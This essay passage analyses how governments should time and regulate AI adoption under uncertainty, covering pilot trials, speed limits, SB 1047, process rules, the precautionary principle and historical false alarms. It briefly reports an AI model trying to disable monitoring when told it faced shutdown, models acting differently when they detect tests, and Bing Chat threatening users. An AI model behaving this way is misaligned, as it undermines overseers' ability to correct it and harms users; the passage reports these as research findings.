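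In the two-period example, suppose instead that people can learn only by doing. A country that waits would then learn nothing. It would gain 0 in the first period and face the same odds in the second, so full use would be worth 3. Irreversible full use from the first period is still worth 3 + 3 = 6, because the country could not act on the news anyway. Waiting was the better choice before, but it is now worse than full use.

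A small trial does better than either. Suppose the country uses the system at one-tenth scale, cannot undo that tenth, and learns the truth from it:

- The first period is worth one-tenth of 3, or 0.3.
- If the system is safe, the country expands to full use in the second period, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- If the system is harmful, the country is stuck with a tenth of the harm, which subtracts 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

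The total is 0.3 + 9 − 0.6 = 8.7, nearly as high as the total for waiting when the truth became clear on its own. Companies that buy AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, finds that a cheap and informative pilot is better than either deploying immediately or waiting passively.

The trial does well here because a tenth of full use is assumed to always reveal whether the system is harmful. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of full use. A one-tenth trial of a harmful system would then reveal the harm only one time in ten. The other nine times, the country would see nothing wrong, expand, and lose 60. The second period is then worth 9 + 0.1 × [0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × (−60)] = 3.54, and the trial as a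 whole is worth 3.84, less than the 6 from irreversible full use. The best plan under this assumption is to start at three-quarters of full use, which is worth about 6.4.

Whether small trials are worthwhile depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice in a noticeable share of conversations, a trial with a few thousand users will reveal it. A trial of that size would probably miss a failure that affects one user in a million. It would also miss harms that appear only when almost everyone uses a system, such as a fall in entry-level jobs.

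Gans developed his model in response to Acemoglu and Lensman, and it leads to the opposite advice when AI use is reversible. A country that can learn about the harm only by using AI should then either adopt it fully at once or not at all, and the prospect of learning makes adoption worthwhile at higher risks. In the two-period example, a single period of use has a positive expected value only if the chance of harm, p, is below 1/7, about 14%. If use is reversible and reveals whether AI is harmful, its expected value over the two periods is 20 − 80p, which is positive when p is below 25%. Between 14% and 25%, the country should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful.

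When use cannot be undone, the reversal is only partial. A planner optimistic enough to adopt AI without further information should still slow down somewhat, as in the plan that starts at three-quarters. A pessimistic planner who would otherwise avoid AI may have reason to permit a little use in order to learn.

Which assumption fits AI is a factual question, and the answer depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory research to work when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as medicines often do. He doubts it can show how people will adapt. For example, generative AI might make students less motivated at first but later give them new ways to learn, and a short experiment would pick up only the first effect.

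Researchers can often study the dangers that most alarm governments without releasing a model widely. Uplift studies of biological weapons are a form of learning by waiting, because they need volunteers and a laboratory but no public release. The gap between AI's scores on virology tests and its help to novices showed that these studies are imperfect, but releasing a model widely to find out whether it leads to an epidemic would be far too dangerous.

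### Speed limits when companies know more

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans all assume that the planner sees all the available evidence. In practice, AI companies see much of it first, and a regulator may not know what they can learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, looked for a rule that works well despite this ignorance. In their model, people learn both by doing and by waiting, and nobody can scale a technology back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it gains more than society does from success or suffers less from failure.

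The resulting rule caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. The company may go slower without penalty, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no other rule guarantees society a better result, whatever the company learns. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator cannot improve on her own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan's value. If the company knows more, the limit lets it depart from the plan only by going slower, which it will do when it has bad news or expects that important news may come. Because the company is keener on the technology than society is, any reason strong enough to make the company slow down is also strong enough for society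 to want it to. On average, then, society does at least as well as under the regulator's own plan.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, explains why they prefer a firm limit to a tax. If the only possible harm is a rare disaster, each month without one makes the company slightly more optimistic, perhaps just enough to keep going and pay the tax. A regulator with the same beliefs would want to stop, because society would bear more of the damage. With an unlucky pattern of evidence, this "weak optimism" can lead to losses of any size under a tax, whereas a firm limit stops the company however optimistic it is.

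Among the rules with the best guarantee, a speed limit is also the only one that the regulator never has a reason to abandon for another type of rule. This is an advantage for a government whose promises companies may doubt.

The proof supports a type of rule but not a particular level of strictness, so a reader can accept it and still oppose any limit that would slow AI today. A regulator who starts out confident that AI is safe would set a limit so high that it restricted nobody. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. They write that more powerful systems had not done significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal.

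### Lead time and the value of preparation

Besides restricting use, a government can allow it and prepare for the harm. In the two-period example, suppose that use will continue in both periods whatever anyone learns. By spending 1 in the first period, the country can build a safeguard that cuts the second-period harm from 60 to 20. The safeguard saves 40 if the system is harmful, so it saves 40p on average, where p is the chance of harm. It is worth building when 40p exceeds 1, or when p exceeds 2.5%.

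At the original 10%, spending 1 on the safeguard saves the country 4 on average. The spending is sensible even though nine times out of ten the system will turn out to be safe and the money will be wasted. The 2.5% threshold for preparation is about a third of the 7.7% needed to justify postponing irreversible use, because postponement gives up the gains of the first period, while preparation only requires paying for the safeguard. These figures come from invented numbers, but the same pattern will appear wherever a safeguard is cheap compared with the benefits of use.

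The safeguard is worth building early because of its lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. If the country could build it instantly, it would do better to wait until it knew whether the system was harmful, and spend the 1 only if it was. The average cost would then be 0.1, for the same saving of 4. But the safeguard takes a whole period to build, so a country that waits for proof won't have it ready when the harm comes.

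Gans gives an example in which late action is nearly worthless. AI can now produce convincing false documents and recordings of historical events. Libraries could protect the historical record by giving digital copies a time stamp that nobody can alter. Someone who later produced a supposedly old recording without a stamp would have trouble convincing anyone that it was genuine. But a stamp proves only that a file existed when it was stamped, so stamping is most useful before forgeries become common.

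Preparation is less valuable when people can easily stop using the system. In the example, a country that can withdraw a harmful system suffers no harm in the second period, so it gains nothing from the safeguard. The ability to stop quickly is then the better protection, although it may take time to build.

Lead time can also be a reason to slow development, if a remedy would not otherwise be ready in time. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit remains the best rule when time makes a dangerous technology safer as well as better understood. But extra time protects people only if someone uses it to build protection. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of each month spent with a powerful AI model from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Going more slowly adds months without changing the number of steps, so by itself it somewhat increases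 the total danger.

Slowing down therefore helps only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A government promises to keep the monthly chance of losing control of AI below a ceiling, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival cannot catch up. Without protection, the risk from the most advanced model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it about 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power, the work takes about 17 months.

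Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the permitted delay gives the company 30 months, enough to fit in 17 months of safety work. If research were half as productive, the same work would take about 34 months and the government could not keep both promises. Gan's main plan does the safety research first and then develops the stronger models. At the lowest productivity that lets the government keep both promises, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These inputs are guesses by one fairly pessimistic group, so the percentages are not forecasts. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the productivity of safety research matters, and supporters and opponents of a slowdown could try to estimate it.

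### Rivals, poor regulators and rigid rules

The models of Acemoglu and Lensman, of Gans, and of Koh and Sanguanmoo all describe a single society with a capable regulator and no rival country. Suppose that in the two-period example a rival uses the AI system whatever happens, and that a harmful system does 60 of harm a period to everyone, including countries that don't use it. Using the system now is still worth 6. Waiting is worth −6 in the first period and 9 − 6 = 3 in the second, a total of −3. By waiting, the country gives up 9 in benefits and prevents no harm. The safeguard, however, still saves 4 for a cost of 1.

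This is why Gollier and Treich (2003) do not expect precaution to emerge by itself in a competitive economy or in response to global pollution. The problem is less serious for local harms, because a country can keep a harmful tutoring program out of its own schools whatever its neighbors do. Where the harm crosses borders, an agreement that also binds the rival would restore the value of waiting. Li Gan models competition only as a fixed deadline, so the rival in his model never responds to what the leading country does.

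Regulators also make mistakes. Waiting was worth 9 in the example because the country used the system in the second period exactly when it was safe. If the regulator approves a harmful system with probability m, waiting is worth only 9 − 6m. At m = 1/2 it is worth 6, the same as going ahead at once. A regulator is more likely to approve a harmful model if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

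A regulator can also keep a safe system off the market, either because she misreads the evidence or because her government cannot repeal a rule it no longer needs. If the probability of this is f, and she makes no other mistakes, waiting is worth 9(1 − f), which is worse than irreversible use once f exceeds one-third. The case for a temporary restriction therefore depends on the restriction being lifted if the system is safe. People may reasonably doubt that it will be, because some emergency rules have lasted for decades.

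*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) analyzes the case where both the damage and the cost of the policy are irreversible. In its example, a policy to stop a pollutant has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Adopting it now is $0.5 billion better than never adopting it. Waiting ten years to learn how harmful the pollutant is would be better still, by $87 million, because there is an even chance that the government will never need to spend the money. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is $162 million better than waiting.

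Neither irreversible damage nor irreversible policy automatically takes priority. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. AI policies vary widely in how easily they can be reversed. A company can remove a filter in a day, but a government that breaks up a research team or drives an industry abroad may not be able to restore it.

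### Which assumptions decide the answer

The case for restricting a system early is strongest when people cannot undo its release but can learn about its dangers beforehand. An open-weight model that might help attackers fits fairly well, because testers can study it before anyone publishes its weights. The case is weakest for a model that runs on a company's own servers and whose harms appear quickly in use. The company should normally release such a model, watch it carefully and be ready to withdraw it.

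Harms are hardest to deal with when people can discover them only through wide use and cannot reverse them afterward. If AI companions gradually weakened people's friendships, a small trial might reveal little, and by the time wide use had revealed more, many people might depend on the companions. Better research methods are valuable in such cases. In the example, the country's best choice is worth 6 if it can learn nothing in time, and 9 if research can reveal the truth by the end of the first period. The research is therefore worth up to 3 to the country, and a discussion that showed researchers what to look for would account for part of that value.

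The calculations need a probability of harm, and nobody knows that probability for the most serious dangers. But a decision often depends only on whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance of harm in the two-period example range from 3% to 30%. They should all support the safeguard, because even 3% is above its threshold of 2.5%. They will still disagree about whether to postpone irreversible use, because the threshold for postponing is 7.7%, which falls within their range.

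## How much evidence should be needed first?

How much evidence a government should have before it acts depends on what it plans to do. But in much of the debate over "evidence-based AI policy", people treat regulation as a single thing that the evidence either supports or doesn't. The debate became prominent in 2024, when California nearly enacted a law about disasters that no AI model had yet caused.

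### The veto of SB 1047

The California bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. One clause would also have forbidden the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

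Four well-known professors supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointing out that it did not set up a licensing system.

Opponents of SB 1047 said the evidence was missing. NetChoice, a technology trade association, described the harms as "entirely theoretical" in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a more careful case in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She also objected that nobody had yet developed standard tests that developers could use to determine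 with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm, so developers would have been liable under standards that did not exist.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people would use it. He wrote that any such law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but he agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

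Only part of this is an argument about evidence. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to cover more models or choose them differently, not to wait. The complaint about use is strong for systems that screen job applicants or advise doctors, but weaker for biological weapons, because an attacker could get help from a chatbot released for ordinary office work.

### A high standard for "highly committal" policy

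Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a short statement arguing that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. They reasoned that a major law may do more harm than good if legislators don't clearly understand the risks it addresses.

They wanted researchers to measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older technology such as search engines. SB 1047 contained a version of this idea, as it did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

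The statement still supports transparency requirements for advanced models, suggests that a register of capable models might help, and calls for an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of harm from actual use. It also proposes a "blueprint" that matches possible findings to policy responses. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive could then agree on what to do if it does. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, noted that this closely resembles if-then commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a specific ability. Transformer also pointed out that the required evidence cannot be the catastrophe itself, which ideally will never happen.

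The statement's main weakness is that it defines neither "highly committal" nor "high standard". Surely a ban on release is highly committal and a register isn't, but a compulsory yearly audit could be classed either way. Much of SB 1047 was similarly hard to classify.

### Why the existing evidence may mislead

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave the fullest reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, and that a government that waits for more to accumulate will therefore systematically neglect some of them.

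One cause is selective disclosure. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers and researchers could not learn from it.

How much a lack of published evidence should reassure people depends on how often developers publish bad results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people put the chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability at 10%. The developer runs a test that would detect the ability 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the developer always publishes bad results and none has been published, the chance falls to about 2%. If the developer publishes only a quarter of its bad results, the chance falls only to about 8%. In both cases, opponents of a rule could truthfully say that there is no published evidence of danger.

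Another cause is that some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can readily find and reduce a model's openly hostile statements about a social group, but the model may still show subtler prejudice in its choice of words. Casper and colleagues also cite a review which found that many safety tests mostly measured a model's general ability. Unprecedented disasters are the hardest to measure, because a system can work well until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth.

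The third cause is money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. In one study, most academic computer scientists had worked for or received funding from large technology companies. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with those that tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used to delay regulation. They also found that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement, including Meta's vice president for AI research, had ties to AI or technology companies that the statement did not disclose.

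The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not refute the statement, since most signatories had no such reason to support it. The wider argument about bias shows that a lack of published evidence is poor grounds for confidence. That does not mean the hidden risks are large, because some unpublished results may be reassuring.

### Process rules and substantive rules

If evidence is poor because companies hold it or nobody has collected it, a government can make rules that produce more. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two types of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they work and what they report. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule.

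They argue that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But it is a reason to introduce a process rule. A government that doesn't know whether a type of model is dangerous may make a mistake by banning it, but the same ignorance makes a test report more valuable.

This also answers part of Newsom's objection to thresholds. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, so it is a poor basis for forbidding models. But if crossing the threshold only requires a company to register its model, a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork.

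Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for rules of this kind, none of which depends on knowing in advance which risk is real.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Documentation | Registration of frontier models; basic facts and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risk; monitoring after release; security measures; computing resources; shutdown procedures |
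| Accountability | Access to these documents for authorities and, with sensitive parts removed, for the public; power for courts to compare developers' documents |
| Other practices | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

Registration is the simplest example. A developer would tell the government about each frontier system, including those it uses only internally, so officials would know which systems exist. Independent risk assessment goes further by having an outside body examine the system and report what access it had, which methods it used and what it found. Readers could then tell whether a reassuring result came from thorough testing or a brief test of the public version.

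The third example, comparison in court, is meant to keep the documents from becoming a formality. If someone sued a developer over a harm, the court could compare its safety records with those of its competitors, and a developer that had done much less would look negligent. At present, companies often have an incentive not to keep such records. Lawyers advise them not to write down dangers, because a written warning can help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that was required to keep records could not protect itself by staying ignorant of the dangers.

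By the same paper's count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 objectives, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute. No jurisdiction in the comparison had given its courts the power to compare documents.

Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that 15 sets of duties would burden developers. They reply that process rules are generally much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. The second is that process rules are a slippery slope toward heavier regulation. They concede that regulation tends to grow, but argue that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that there is no good reason to keep such information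 from a democracy.

### Are process rules as cheap as their supporters think?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an American law, gives reason for doubt. On paper it regulates only process, requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects without forbidding them to go ahead. But *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) recounts how lawsuits made the reviews broader and more complex over the years, making them longer and more expensive. Some people now see the law as a tool for blocking projects. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts that NEPA was a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

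The comparison with NEPA is a stronger objection to some of the 15 objectives than to others. NEPA became expensive because a project may have to wait for its review, and opponents can challenge the review in court. Registering a model causes no such delay, but an independent assessment could if the law required it before release and let third parties sue over its quality. A government that wants cheap process rules should therefore set deadlines and limit who can sue over the paperwork, though limiting lawsuits would weaken the pressure that Casper and colleagues want from the courts.

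The promises of large developers are also weak evidence that costs are low. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford a team of risk assessors, but a small firm or a university may not be able to. A threshold based on training costs would exempt most small firms and universities. It would not help developers of open-weight models meet a duty to monitor use after release, because they often cannot see what people do with the files.

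Process rules can also achieve too little. New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias and publish the results. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because officials handled complaints badly and made inaccurate checks. A compulsory assessment of a frontier model could give false confidence, because the model may detect the test and behave differently.

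Poor information may not be worth much even if it is free. In the earlier two-period example, waiting was no better than irreversible use once the regulator approved harmful systems half the time. An audit that usually misses the danger would therefore not justify a delay, though it might still be worthwhile if the country could use the system during the audit.

The line between the two types of rule is also less clear than the food example suggests. SB 1047 consisted mostly of process duties, but its one ban would have stopped a developer from releasing a model if tests had revealed an unreasonable risk. Without such a consequence, a company could document a serious danger and release the model anyway. But if test results can block a release, companies have a reason to test less thoroughly.

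The reply about slippery slopes is convincing against people who simply want to keep the facts from legislators, but less so against those who fear that legislators will misread the facts. Legislators might, for instance, ban a model because of its score on a virology test, even if the model gave novices little practical help. More disclosure will lead to better rules only if governments also employ people who can interpret what is disclosed.

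These doubts are reasons to design process rules carefully and to start with the lightest, but they don't justify waiting. The two sides held similar views on the lightest measures. The 2024 statement supported transparency requirements and reports of harm, though its signatories wanted further study of what developers should disclose and which models to include. Casper and colleagues thought governments could begin at once, and they considered the statement's milestones too vague to guide anyone.

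### What counts as evidence

After the veto, Newsom asked three senior academics for advice on how California should govern frontier models. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had signed the 2024 statement, and the statement's first author became a lead writer of the resulting report, published in June 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a broader view of evidence than the opponents of SB 1047 had. They count observed harm, but also predictions from modeling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great harm.

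Harm is easier to predict in the nuclear example than in most AI cases, because physicists can calculate the force of an explosion from well-tested theory. AI researchers have no comparable theory linking a model's design to the damage it will do. Simulation is more useful for harms that build up through many small decisions. Oil companies' models predicted global warming fairly accurately decades ago, and the California report recommends simulating AI use on a large scale as well as testing individual models.

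In adversarial testing, researchers put a model in situations where it might misbehave. In one test, researchers led OpenAI's o1 model to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal and that someone was watching it. The model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. This is good evidence that the behavior is possible, but it doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situation to provoke it.

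Historical comparison can show how companies and governments behave when a danger is uncertain. The California report's main cases are the early internet, whose designers left security weaknesses that later proved hard to remove, and the tobacco and energy industries, which knew more about the harm than they admitted. The choice of cases matters because anyone who studies only warnings that came true will conclude that early action is worthwhile. Some commenters on the draft made a related complaint, that it described successful policies and left out failures.

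The report also shows how quickly a demand for evidence can become outdated. Lofgren wrote in August 2024 that there was little evidence of mass-casualty harm. By April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. This was a developer's judgment from tests, and nobody had been hurt. The evidence had still grown considerably by the California report's standard, though not by one that counts only observed harm.

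Even so, the report does not recommend a ban or endorse any particular bill. It favors disclosure, outside evaluation, reporting of harms and protection for whistleblowers, and suggests that thresholds based on computing power work best as a first filter. These measures largely match the process rules of Casper and colleagues. California's next frontier-model bill, SB 53, relied on transparency in what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "a light-touch approach".

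### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Process rules do not settle what a government should do when the evidence they produce is still inconclusive. The best-known answer is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that developed mainly in environmental policy. Its versions differ so much that someone can reasonably accept one and reject another.

The weak version holds only that lack of proof is no reason to withhold protection. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, comes close to this. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The weak version defeats the argument that a harm needs no response because it is "entirely theoretical", but it does not determine which response a government should choose.

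A version that also weighs the burden of protective measures adds that protection should be in proportion to the danger. Officials consider how bad the harm would be, how plausible it is, and how much of a burden a measure would impose, including the benefits people would lose. The worse the possible harm and the lighter the burden, the less evidence they need. Critics who think probabilities of AI catastrophe are meaningless will object that officials cannot do this calculation, but officials may only need to know whether the probability is above some threshold.

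The strong version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so that nobody may go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the classic objection that this rule forbids every course of action, including regulation, because nobody can prove that regulation is safe either. Banning a medicine may leave patients to die, and closing nuclear plants may lead to more pollution from coal.

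Defenders can avoid the contradiction by applying the rule only to new technologies, or only to harms from which humanity could not recover. If they choose the first limit, they must explain why harm from a new product is worse than harm from its absence. The second is more promising, because far fewer activities threaten irreversible catastrophe. But it doesn't settle what to do when going ahead and holding back could both lead to one, for instance if one country's restraint allowed a more reckless rival to build the most powerful models.

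Every version also requires someone to have thought of the danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that the EU's AI Act looks precautionary but sorts systems into risk categories as though people could identify the risks beforehand. They would prefer continuous monitoring, with categories that change as harms appear.

### What each version would require for one model

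Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model, and tests have neither shown nor ruled out that it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The developer could release the model immediately, add filters that block dangerous requests, or hold it back for six months while researchers run a thorough uplift study.

Under the weak version, the developer may not reject the filters or the study just because the danger is unproven, but it may still reject them if it decides they cost too much.

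Under the strong version, the developer must keep the model off the market until it can show that the model is safe. Six months might not be enough, because tests cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent. But the model might also help researchers develop a vaccine, and no one can show that going without that vaccine is safe. Applied consistently, the strong version therefore also forbids holding the model back.

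The cost-weighing version requires numbers, and the ones here are invented. An epidemic would cost $100 billion, and experts put the chance that an unfiltered release would cause one at between 0.1% and 1%, so the expected loss is between $100 million and $1 billion. Filters cost $20 million and remove 80% of the risk. This reduces the expected loss by at least $80 million, so the developer should add them whichever expert is right. The remaining expected loss is $20 million to $200 million. The six-month delay would not be worthwhile if it cost users $500 million in lost benefits, even if the study removed all the remaining risk.

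The result changes if the developer plans to publish the model's files, because users could then remove the filters. The expected loss returns to between $100 million and $1 billion, and the delay is worth its cost if the chance of an epidemic is above 0.5%. The experts' estimates fall on both sides of that figure, so they may still disagree about whether to delay.

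## How have earlier warnings turned out?

When experts disagree about how likely a harm is, they can look at how earlier warnings turned out. Researchers studying other technologies have documented many dangers that governments ignored for too long and only a few confirmed false alarms, but they mostly looked for ignored dangers. Warnings about generative AI have often been right about the kind of harm but wrong about its timing or size.

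### The search for false alarms

All 14 case studies in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) concern dangers, such as asbestos, that governments were slow to act on. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none they considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports two candidates for later study: the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail at the start of 2000.

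In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had described as overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases, all American, met both conditions.

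| Case | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Had more corn planted because it expected the disease to return |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Began vaccinating the whole population against an epidemic that never came |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required warning labels because it believed the sweetener caused cancer |
| Food irradiation | Was reluctant to allow a treatment that kills germs in food |

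About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. For example, a US government program found that acid rain, which critics had dismissed, damaged some sensitive mountain forests. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The rest were mostly warnings that no government had acted on, or cases in which critics had considered only one of several dangers.

In an article published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the precautionary principle, objected that this definition makes false alarms hard to confirm. It has a point. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies later found no link, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false alarm, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Their exclusion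 makes sense in a study of regulation, but the episode shows that a mistaken warning can do harm even if no government acts on it.

The definition also leaves out excessive rules against small but real risks. If a government bans a product before anyone has used it, researchers may never gather the safety evidence that would show the ban was a mistake. Of the four confirmed cases, only food irradiation involved holding back a new technology. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often such restrictions are mistaken.

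Four out of 88 is also not the share of all early warnings that prove false, because the list contains only cases that critics had complained about. The case studies of ignored dangers do not give this share either. The European Environment Agency chose them on the advice of its editors, advisers and scientific committee, and most were written by people who had long worked on the hazard they described. The studies show that governments sometimes ignore good evidence, but not how often a new warning should be believed.

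To measure how often warnings prove true, researchers would have to list all the warnings from some period, whatever their outcome. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* came closer by examining 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from DDT to contraceptive pills. Mazur looked for early signs that separated the true warnings from the false ones, such as who first raised the alarm, what biases they had and how the media covered it. These signs can help people judge a new warning but cannot settle whether it is true.

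It can also be reasonable to act on a warning that turns out to be a false alarm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, one fatally, with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford approved $135 million for vaccines. The 1968 epidemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the money was well spent as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7%.

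Officials could still have chosen a better plan. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long. They had reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the large outbreaks began. But about 40 million people received the 1976 vaccine, and the campaign led to some deaths. Storing the vaccine would have wasted much of the same money but exposed no one to the side effects.

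### Genetic engineering, ozone and tobacco

In 1974 leading American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and spread cancer, though nobody had observed such a harm. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few would remain off limits.

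The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and began to relax them within about three years as the danger came to look smaller. The feared epidemic never came, and the safeguards probably weren't the reason, because scientists later did many of the same experiments under lighter rules without a disaster. Asilomar therefore looks like a false alarm that caused little disruption. The pause lasted months, and American patients could buy insulin from genetically engineered bacteria by 1982. The disruption was small because the restrictions were narrow and the agency that funded much of the research was willing to lift them.

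Governments had better evidence when they acted to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly shown that CFCs caused this loss. The treaty at first required wealthy countries to halve their use of CFCs, and governments later tightened it to a full phase-out.

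Slides from the Collaborative for Health and Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action taken since 1987 will avoid 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. These figures come from a model of a world without the treaty, so nobody can check them by observation. But scientists can check the chemistry in the atmosphere, so this is one of the best-supported examples of early action preventing harm. This example supports acting before proof is complete, but not acting on suspicion alone.

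The evidence against tobacco was strong long before governments took firm action. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General declared in 1964 that smoking caused the disease in men. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies drowned out independent research when it might have changed policy, and how weaker federal rules then overrode stronger state ones. The delay did enormous harm, and years of lawsuits eventually cost the companies a great deal of money. The main failure was to ignore or obscure what researchers had already found, so tobacco is better evidence for disclosure and independent research than for acting under uncertainty, which people often cite it to support.

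### Nuclear power and the early Internet

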